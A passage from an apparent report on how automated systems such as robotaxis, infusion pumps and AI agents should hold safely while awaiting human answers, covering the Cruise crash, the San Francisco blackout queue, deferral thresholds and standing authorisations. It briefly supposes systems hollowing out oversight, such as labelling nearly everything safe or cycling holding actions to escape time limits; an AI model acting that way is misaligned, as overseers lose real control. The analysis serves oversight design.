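The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, SAE International requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and as Koopman notes, the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

The suitable stopped state depends on the place and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. Neither example is controversial, but there is a dispute about cars that stop in a lane they could have left with better software.

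In a 2022 post for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach with whatever its automated driving system can still do. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the driving system. Three cases show the difference.

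- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car can't reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected, since no driving system could have done better.
- A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everybody. Stopping in the lane is again both.
- A collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, so it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed.

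Smith therefore argues that the expected minimal risk condition should be a stop outside any active lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible. Without this minimum standard, he says, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can reach, a car that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and so qualifies as level 4. Level 3 would then disappear, even though its standard example is a car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond.

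For the same reason, Smith has doubts about robotaxis that pause in a live lane to ask for advice, as some did during the San Francisco power cut. If a car has to block traffic until a remote worker answers, other road users depend on that answer much as they depend on the driver of a level 3 car.

I find the circularity argument convincing as a point about labels, but the Cruise crash shows how a careless version of the floor could do harm.

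If regulators count every stop in a lane as a failure, designers have a reason to make cars pull over even when the cars can't detect what is around them. Under Smith's version, the car with the broken sensors has failed, but it should still take the safest action it can, which is to stay in the lane. The Cruise car was in a similar position, except that its software did not register how little information it had. A sound floor therefore also needs a rule that a car may leave the lane only after confirming that its path is clear.

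The industry is developing a more precise vocabulary for stopping driverless vehicles. In December 2025, AVSC, an industry safety consortium, published a taxonomy of the ways such a vehicle can be stopped (AVSC, 2025).

### What the 2026 UN rules settle

The UN's new regulation on automated driving uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The regulation is still legally a draft, because the period for objections, which opened on 30 July 2026, runs until the end of January 2027.

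Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on an earlier draft of the parallel global rules, describes requirements that a car avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic and that it move to a minimal risk condition where necessary. These requirements can conflict, as they did for Cruise, and neither defines an acceptable place to stop.

The proposed guidance doesn't fill this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the performance requirements specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state should be. The guidance calls for the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and still lists stopping in lane as an example.

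Reporting has a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report, notes that they have to report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an "unsafe location", a term the regulation doesn't define. They also don't have to report under that heading if the car reaches the condition but comes into conflict with somebody on the way. The Cruise car's pullover would arguably have been such a case, although other headings may well cover a crash with an injury. Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to state whether the car had begun such a fallback and whether it was using remote assistance. That would make it much easier to find out which holding actions cause harm.

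The drafting group also lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The new rules therefore don't resolve Smith's question about pausing for advice, and a company that complies with them still has to decide where its cars should wait.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

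Because of the last four words, a button that merely cuts the power would not be enough for a fail-operational system. The Article doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what one is and make sure the system can reach it. The Article also covers only a person's decision to stop the system, and does not require an unsure system to stop by itself. Cars fall largely outside these requirements because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval laws.

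The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

### Five questions about a holding action

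Neither the standards nor the law specifies which holding action to use, so the designer needs a way to compare the candidates. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong.

- How much harm does it do per minute? Count everybody affected, and check whether the rate rises as the wait goes on.
- How long can it last? A battery, a drug supply or the length of clear road may set the limit.
- Can the system undo it? Slowing down is easy to reverse, and moving a car off an injured person is not.
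- Who else is exposed? People outside the task, such as the drivers behind a stopped car, have not agreed to bear the risk and may not know about it.
- Does it keep later options open? The answer is worth little if the system can no longer act on it.

The following table applies them to three systems. The entries are rough judgements, and the details of a real case could change them.

| Holding action | Harm per minute | How long it can last | Undo it? | Who else is exposed | Later options |
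|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car after a collision: stay put, hazard lights on | Low on a slow street, high on a motorway | Until help arrives | Yes | Traffic behind | All open |
| Car after a collision: pull over | Low once parked | Hours | Not if someone is underneath | Anyone close to the car | Harm may already be done |
| Pump giving a blood pressure drug: stop | High within minutes | A few minutes | Only partly | Nobody | Close quickly |
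| Same pump: continue at the last confirmed rate | Low if that rate still suits the patient | Until the drug or battery runs out | Mostly | Nobody | Open |
| Database change: pause with the data locked | Rises as users queue | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Everyone who uses the data | Open |
| Database change: cancel and restore the old state | Almost none | No limit | Yes, by starting again | Few | Open, but the work is lost |

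What the pump should do while it waits for a nurse depends on the drug. Noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, wears off within minutes, so stopping the infusion could kill the patient before the nurse arrives. With morphine, continuing is the greater danger, because too much can stop a patient's breathing, while a short interruption mainly causes pain. If a manufacturer programs the same holding action for every drug, it will therefore be dangerous for some of them.

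The database entry applies only when the whole change is a single *transaction*, a group of steps that the database either completes together or cancels together. Larger changes often consist of many transactions. Suppose an automated system is moving a shop's customers to a new table and pauses to ask a question after moving 60 per cent of them. If the website reads only the old table, it may miss new orders from the customers who have moved, and restoring the old state could delete those orders. Neither pausing nor restoring is then safe. The designer should have arranged the steps so that the website works at every point, for instance by having it read both tables until the move is complete.

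### How response latency changes the choice

Once the designer has ruled out actions that could do irreversible harm, it is possible to compare the rest by expected harm. For one holding action this is

k + r × E[min(T, d)] + P(T > d) × N

*k* is the harm from starting the action, *r* is the harm per minute, *T* is the time it takes to get a response, and *d* is the longest the action can last. If no response has come by *d*, *N* is the expected harm from then on, including harm from whatever the system does next.

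Suppose a driverless taxi comes to confusing roadworks and asks for advice. Stopping in the lane does 0.5 units of harm at once and 3 per minute after that. Pulling into a loading bay does 2 units at once, because the manoeuvre is awkward, and 0.1 per minute after that. The taxi can also crawl towards the roadworks for 30 seconds, which does harm at a rate of 1 unit per minute, and then pull into a bay if it still has no answer. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, the expected harm is as follows.

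| Average response latency | Stop in lane | Pull into the bay | Crawl, then pull into the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 minutes | 15.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Stopping in the lane is never the best choice here, though it looks tolerable to a designer who expects answers in ten seconds. If answers take five minutes on a busy night, stopping does about six times as much harm as either alternative. Crawling first is best as long as answers take less than about 2.2 minutes on average. A system that tracks how many questions are already waiting can therefore choose better than one that always does the same thing.

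### Could the system simply carry on?

One objection is that letting a system choose what to do while it waits gives it a lot of freedom. If a designer tells it to continue with the safe parts of a task, and it classifies nearly everything as safe, asking the person becomes a formality. A system that is unsure what to do may be just as unreliable at judging what is safe to do in the meantime. Even a harmless holding action can amount to a decision if the system repeats it often enough, as when the Friday agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times.

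A good reply is that the designer should list the permitted holding actions in advance, each with its conditions and a time limit, and let the system choose only from that list. Car makers already do roughly this. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sets out fallback behaviours for different surroundings and vehicle states, and UN Regulation 157 specifies what a lane keeping system does during the ten seconds after a take-over request.

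For the blood pressure pump, a hypothetical list might allow it to continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed, with an alarm sounding, for up to ten minutes. It could then call a second nurse and the doctor on duty while continuing at the same rate. It would never be allowed to raise the dose without an answer. The hospital would have to set the times for each drug.

A system that has a list of actions can still choose the wrong one. The Cruise car had, in effect, such a list. According to the recall report, its response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The options included remaining stationary, but the software misclassified the collision and chose the wrong one. Each action therefore needs a condition that the system can positively confirm. If the system can't confirm any of the conditions, it should take the action that is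 easiest to reverse.

Separate software should enforce the time limits, and the clock should run from the first question. Otherwise, a system that gets a fresh ten minutes whenever it changes its holding action could alternate between two of them indefinitely. The last action on the list must be one the system can sustain for as long as necessary, such as staying parked or leaving the database in its old state. The pump has no such action, because its drug will run out. Its list has to end with a person at the bedside, and the hospital has to make sure somebody can get there before the syringe is empty.

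## Planning for many requests at once

A hospital can usually get a nurse to one pump before its syringe is empty, but this is much harder if a fault sets off the alarm on every pump on the ward at once. Designers mostly measure response times on ordinary days, when requests arrive one at a time. Responses can take many times longer when a single event causes hundreds of systems to request help together. The best-documented case is a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo's driverless taxis queueing for advice.

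### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

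They also worked for the first few hours of this one. The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also speaks for the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
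| about 12:00 | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| about 3:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
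| 5:43 | Dispatchers ring Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a street near a fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports than at any other time of the day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the regulator's term for a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. The cars averaged about two stoppages each, but some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion.

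The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at a different signal, they would have crossed most of them without a long wait. The technology for crossing dark junctions mostly worked, and the weak point was the queue for advice. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman calling the event an "operational management failure".

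Waymo could have suspended its service sooner. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo told the city's supervisors it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when electricity would return were too optimistic.

### What the city recorded and what it inferred

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one took 53 minutes.

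Other statements in the filing are inferences. The city believes that dispatchers spent most of the call time on hold, but says it can't document this in detail. It also believes, plausibly, that staff left many incidents unreported because they were busy with the emergency. It calculated from Waymo's 96 per cent figure that up to 64 cars may have needed manual retrieval, and assumed that these had blocked the road for a long time. Waymo later told KQED that its own staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62, so the number was about right. The assumption about long blockages is less certain, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

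The two sides also disagree about how often first responders had to move a car themselves. The city counts at least four incidents, and Waymo knows of two.

The comparison with the previous Saturday can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, as the city acknowledges. A stopped car causes more disruption when the streets are already jammed, and more people are likely to report it. The ambulance and fire delays are stronger evidence, because dispatch records connect each one to a particular car.

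An emergency on 8 June 2025 had already provided a warning. Dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, totaling 38 minutes, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Why average load says little about the peak

Suppose 829 cars each ask one question an hour, at unrelated times. About 14 questions then arrive in an average minute, and more than 30 arrive in only about one minute in 20,000. A manager could safely staff for this. But a blackout makes all the cars unsure for the same reason, so several hundred may ask within a few minutes.

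Average demand can be a misleading guide to how many agents are needed. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required one minute of an agent's time, questions spread evenly over six hours would have kept about 19 agents busy. If the same questions had all arrived within one hour, Waymo would have needed 117 agents.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. It has not published the figure for the day of the blackout, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, so any estimate of the queue is rough. If each of the 829 cars asks once at the same moment and an answer takes a minute, 70 agents need about 12 minutes to clear the queue, assuming no other car needs help. If the other 2,171 cars each ask once an hour, clearing the queue takes more than 24 minutes.

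Waymo says its agents normally answer within seconds. If an answer takes ten seconds, the queue clears in about two minutes, so a single wave of requests can't easily explain an hour of trouble. The cars probably sent more requests at later junctions, and agents probably needed longer than usual to judge a crossing full of confused drivers. In an early statement, included in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, Waymo also blamed poor local connectivity, which extra agents would not have fixed. Its January filing doesn't mention connectivity.

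A small staff shortage can also create a long queue. If cars send 80 questions per minute and the agents can answer 70, 550 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, and the next one will wait almost eight minutes.

Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how many remote agents a driverless fleet needs for a given level of reliability, in work they later titled *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*. A standard result from queueing theory shows why batches matter. Suppose the questions keep *R* agents busy on average, there are always enough agents, and answer times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution). If questions arrive independently in batches of *n*, the standard deviation of the number of busy agents is

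√(R × (n + 1) / 2)

If an average of 50 agents are busy, the standard deviation is 7 when questions come one at a time and 23 when they come in batches of 20. A centre that staffs for two standard deviations above the average needs 64 agents in the first case and 96 in the second, although the average workload is the same.

*Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated drone fleets. Fleets sized with a standard telephone-traffic formula sometimes ran out of spare drones. In the two hardest scenarios, 95 and 100 per cent of these shortages fell within the busiest tenth of five-minute periods.

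An event that causes many requests at once can also make outside help harder to get. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency operators received about 40 per cent more calls than usual and the fire department 58 per cent more, so the people who might have moved a stranded car were unusually busy. A backup plan that relies on the police or tow trucks should assume that many others will need them at the same time.

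### Network delay is small beside the queue

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies how long a signal takes to travel between a car and a remote agent.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for agents in the US, 250 for those abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
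| Aurora, Tesla | No figure given |

Markey's office treats the differences as a safety problem and criticises Waymo for placing half its agents overseas. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the agents' location had made no difference during the blackout. The figures for network delay support Jain. Using an overseas agent adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, and even the slowest round trip in the table takes only one second, which is short compared with the wait at the end of a 12-minute queue.

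Network delay matters much more when a person steers the car remotely than when they only give it advice. At 10 miles per hour, the limit for Tesla's remote drivers, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. A designer whose system only asks for advice should spend money on shortening the queue before reducing network delay.

### Triage by harm

When questions pile up, the simplest improvement is to answer the most urgent ones first rather than in order of arrival. Suppose 20 of the 829 waiting cars are blocking an emergency route. If agents take questions in a random order and spend one minute on each, those 20 cars get answers after more than six minutes on average. If agents take those cars first, they get answers after one minute, and the other cars wait only about eight seconds longer on average.

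*FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that could do this sorting. It gives each vehicle an urgency score and writes a short explanation of the scene, because an agent who switches from one car to another has to work out again what is happening. But the score may be wrong when the software misinterprets the scene. For example, it may not detect that an ambulance is stuck two streets behind a stopped car.

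In San Francisco the dispatchers did know, but Waymo had them on hold. A first responder's report should therefore go to the front of the queue of cars instead of into a separate telephone queue. Triage should also include a maximum wait for low-priority questions, since a car in a quiet street could otherwise wait all evening.

Ranking questions becomes harder when a system might find the answer without a person. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each agent can search old records while it waits for a person, and the model penalises delay more for urgent tasks. In one example, three agents are waiting for the same person. Task A is the most urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question.

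| Waiting | Total cost if A comes first | If B comes first | If C comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two questions waiting, the person should answer A first. Once C joins the queue, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score computed from each task separately can give the right order in both cases. Wang and colleagues use this example to prove that no ranking computed agent by agent is always optimal.

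When all three questions are waiting, simply ranking them by urgency and answering the most urgent first leads to a loss only 4 per cent greater than the best order would.

Wang and colleagues get closer to the best order by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and adding these delays to the penalty for each decision. Suppose two agents have no other work left and can get their answers only from one person, who is available half the time. If a period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2.

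In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each, this method cost on average 18 per cent less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31 per cent less than asking in random order, and 29 per cent less than searching once before asking. Its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible. It cost only about 1 per cent less than a similar method that ignores the other agents, but this advantage grew in larger simulations, reaching 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

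A test with language models doing purchasing tasks gave mixed results. When searching was costly, the method saved roughly 11 per cent compared with ignoring the other agents if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. The 11 per cent figure is rough because the savings varied widely over ten runs. The planning model also assumes that nothing new joins the queue, so it suits a manager with several software agents better than a city full of cars.

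### Asking early and withdrawing questions

A busy agent can be right to ask a person for an answer sooner than an idle one would. An idle agent may do best to search the records first, because a successful search spares the person an interruption. A busy agent that searches has to put off other work, which it could do while waiting for the person to answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a search has an even chance of success and the person is available half the time. Adding one unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

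When many agents ask early, the queue fills with questions, so each agent should withdraw its question once it finds the answer. Likewise, a car that asked for help because a traffic light was out should withdraw its request when the light comes back on. Otherwise, people spend the busiest minutes of the day answering questions that no longer matter.

Withdrawal doesn't always reduce the person's workload. In a similar example, allowing it lowered the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55 and again raised the chance that the person had to answer, from 50 to 75 per cent, because agents ask more readily if they can take a question back. The model also assumes that every successful search is correct, but a real agent may find outdated information, withdraw its question and act on that information without anyone noticing. A log of withdrawn questions lets somebody check a sample later.

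### Asking less when the queue is long

A system can also raise the bar for asking as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best way to do this for a language model that can pass questions to experts who are always right but sometimes busy. Let *h* be the chance that the model's own answer is right, *C* the cost of a mistake and *M(b)* the cost of adding one more question when *b* are already waiting. *M(b)* includes the expert's time and the extra delay. The system should ask if

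C × (1 − h) > M(b)

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) also criticises fixed thresholds because they don't adjust when the number of incoming posts or available reviewers changes.

In the main experiment by Saketos and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35 per cent of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. If no further questions arrive, *M(b)* is 0.25 + 0.03 × (b + 0.65) / 0.35, which gives the limits in the second column below. The third column shows the effect of raising the penalty for a mistake to 100.

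| Questions waiting | Ask if the model's chance of being right is below | Same, if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 35% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 9% | 99.1% |
| 8 (queue full) | Never asks | Never asks |

With seven questions waiting, the system would use an answer that has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. This can make sense for a trivial question, where waiting does more harm than a mistake. When mistakes are serious, the length of the queue hardly affects when the system asks until the queue is full, and then all oversight stops at once. In the model, the system can only use the answer or ask. A real system with a full queue can often take a safe holding action instead, and its designer can reserve some places in the queue for the most dangerous decisions.

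The greatest risk of raising the bar for asking a human as load increases is that it removes oversight when the system's own judgement is least trustworthy, because questions pile up when something unusual has happened. Saketos and colleagues assume that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. But a car's past record at dark signals might come mostly from single broken lights on otherwise normal streets, so it might not predict the car's accuracy during a blackout.

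A system that asks humans less often gets less evidence about its own accuracy, because nobody checks the answers it gives without asking. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is plausible given its checked answers, so it asks more until it has better evidence. Without such checks, confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In their medical test, answers that a model repeated in all 20 attempts were right only 79 per cent of the time for the larger model and 68 per cent for the smaller.

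A sudden rise in questions is evidence that something has gone wrong, so it should alert a manager before it makes any system less likely to ask. If systems do have to ask less often, it is safest to limit the change to decisions they can easily undo.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy is a new way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the signals are dark and stops them from sending the same question hundreds of times. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a television news report, quotes Jain's explanation that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. In the example where ten more questions arrive per minute than the agents can answer, acting 30 minutes earlier would leave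 250 cars waiting instead of 550.

This probably addresses the cause of the December queue better than hiring would, because one decision replaces hundreds. But cases that look identical may differ. A dark junction may be empty, full of pedestrians or under the control of a police officer, as some were that evening. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a car misses an officer's signal, a person reviewing its request might notice the officer, but a message telling cars to cross dark junctions more decisively removes that check.

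A mistake in a shared answer also reaches every car. The agent who misjudged the Austin school bus misled one vehicle, but a wrong instruction to the fleet could have misled all 829. If the message had caused a dangerous error at only one crossing in 1,000, it would have caused about seven such errors in that day's 7,000 crossings.

A designer can limit the damage by making each car confirm the conditions that the shared answer depends on, such as an empty junction with nobody directing traffic. Cars that can't confirm them should still ask. Agents can also check a few of the remaining crossings at random. The message should expire after an hour or so unless someone renews it.

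### Spare staff

To answer 829 one-minute questions within two minutes, a company needs about 415 agents. Employing that many all the time would be expensive, and most would have little to do. The company could instead call in trained reserves, but they help only if the surge lasts longer than they take to start work. If they need 15 minutes, a single 12-minute queue is over before they start. In San Francisco, the problems lasted long enough for reserves to help.

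Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, could not say how many extra people it had hired. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted a workforce that can grow much larger in an emergency.

A bill analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026 proposed at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. For Waymo's February fleet, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The bill would also have required these workers to respond immediately to all calls, which even this ratio can't guarantee. If three cars that share a worker request help at the same time and each request takes a minute to answer, the third car waits two minutes before the worker looks at its request.

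Extra staff don't help much if they are too tired to think. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each question uses up some of a reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve the next one automatically, so a system that refers everything to people can be less safe than one that refers less. If 70 agents had checked all 7,000 crossings, each would have answered about 100 near-identical questions, the kind of work that leads people to click "yes" without looking.

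*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents or adding people when the load exceeds it. It also suggests inserting known errors into the stream of requests to see whether reviewers catch them. A company should run that test during a simulated surge as well as when few requests are coming in.

Before the queue is full, a robotaxi company can stop accepting new trips in the affected area and let its cars finish the ones under way. This reduces the number of future questions without stranding anyone. The company loses business if the alarm turns out to be false, and Waymo's experience suggests that managers will be tempted to wait for better news.

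### California's 2026 response-time rules

California has since set time limits for part of this problem. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law has required companies that run driverless cars to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each car, according to a summary by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces the detailed rules, adopted in April, which require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

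The hotline calls during the blackout lasted five minutes on average, including both waiting and talking. The rule on emergency zones would have applied to the fire that evening. At 5:32, the city sent its first message asking companies to avoid the area, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street 11 minutes later.

Both limits cover only the first step. A company can answer the phone in 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car, and it can send an instruction within two minutes to a car that is boxed in by traffic. The DMV's announcement sets no limit on how long a car may wait for advice from its own company, although those waits originally caused the queue.

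Clearing a zone can also create a new surge of requests. If a large zone suddenly covers hundreds of cars, they all have to leave through the same few streets, and many may need help at once. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that its rules needed to address. An exercise with several hundred simulated cars requesting help at once would be a cheap way to test whether such plans are needed.

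## Authorising action without asking

Extra staff and faster telephone lines can't help when there isn't enough time for anyone to read the question. The only way left to involve a person is to ask in advance, and a standing authorisation records the answer. Paramedics work under similar standing orders, but a paramedic can notice that an order doesn't suit the patient, while a machine acts whenever its trigger condition holds. Engineers, doctors and armed forces have given machines this kind of permission for decades, and some have worked much better than others.

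### Thirty minutes without relying on the operator

Before a nuclear plant may run, its operator must show that the plant can survive a list of foreseeable faults. In the UK, the operator must do this without assuming any human action in about the first 30 minutes of a fault, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation. If a fault needs a faster response, automatic equipment must provide it, with enough capacity, such as cooling water, to manage alone for that time.

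The figure comes from international practice for power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's examples of a cautious assumption are 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. European regulators also use 30 minutes, but they count from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the control room receives the signal.

ONR acknowledges that the number didn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, facing many alarms and not yet sure what has happened, much like the crew of Air France flight 447.

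The rule assigns tasks through a simple calculation. Let *T₁* be the moment the control room receives the signal and *Tₚ* the moment when, on a cautious estimate, the operators have understood the fault and are ready to act. The analysis may count on them only from

T₂ = max(T₁ + 30 minutes, Tₚ)

and they must finish the task before the latest time at which the safety system can usefully start.

Suppose the signal comes at minute 1, the operators are ready at minute 12, the task takes 5 minutes and the deadline is minute 25. The operators would probably finish at minute 17, with 8 minutes to spare. But under the rule they can't begin before minute 31, so the designer has to automate the task. If the deadline were minute 45, the designer could leave the task to the operators.

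A round number has an advantage over a careful estimate here, because a company can't argue it down by being optimistic about its own staff. The drawback is that companies may sometimes install equipment they don't need. ONR allows exceptions if the company can justify them. A crane driver, for instance, is already paying attention, faces only a few obvious faults and always responds by stopping the crane.

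The rule limits what designers may assume. Operators can still start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it continues.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighter jets into the ground because they faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Because a warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, levels the wings, pulls up and hands the aircraft back.

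*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and if it kept interrupting them, they would soon do so and lose its protection.

To find out when an intervention would be a nuisance, test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers measured the comfort limit in time rather than height. Auto GCAS has to act within the *nuisance budget*, which is the time between the point when pilots would no longer find a recovery premature and the last point when the aircraft's hardest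 pull-up would still clear the ground.

A harder pull-up allows it to wait longer. For a straight dive towards flat ground, the pull-up has to begin roughly this long before impact:

t = v × tan(γ/2) / (g × (n − 1))

where *v* is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *n* the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. Auto GCAS uses 5 g, as pilots learn to do in training. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, it has to begin about 1.7 seconds before impact. At 2 g, it would have to begin 6.8 seconds before, when a pilot might well still be diving on purpose.

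The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Each save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious, as in two cases over Nevada reported by Popular Science.

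### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms that start in its lower chambers. It can try to stop one with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. The patient may faint within seconds, so the device acts on settings a doctor chose beforehand.

For years, doctors set implantable defibrillators to react quickly to prevent sudden death. This also led to more *inappropriate therapy*, meaning treatment of a rhythm that isn't life-threatening. In an earlier trial, more than 80 per cent of inappropriate shocks were responses to fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

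The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss et al., 2012) tested whether the devices should be slower to act. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
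| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

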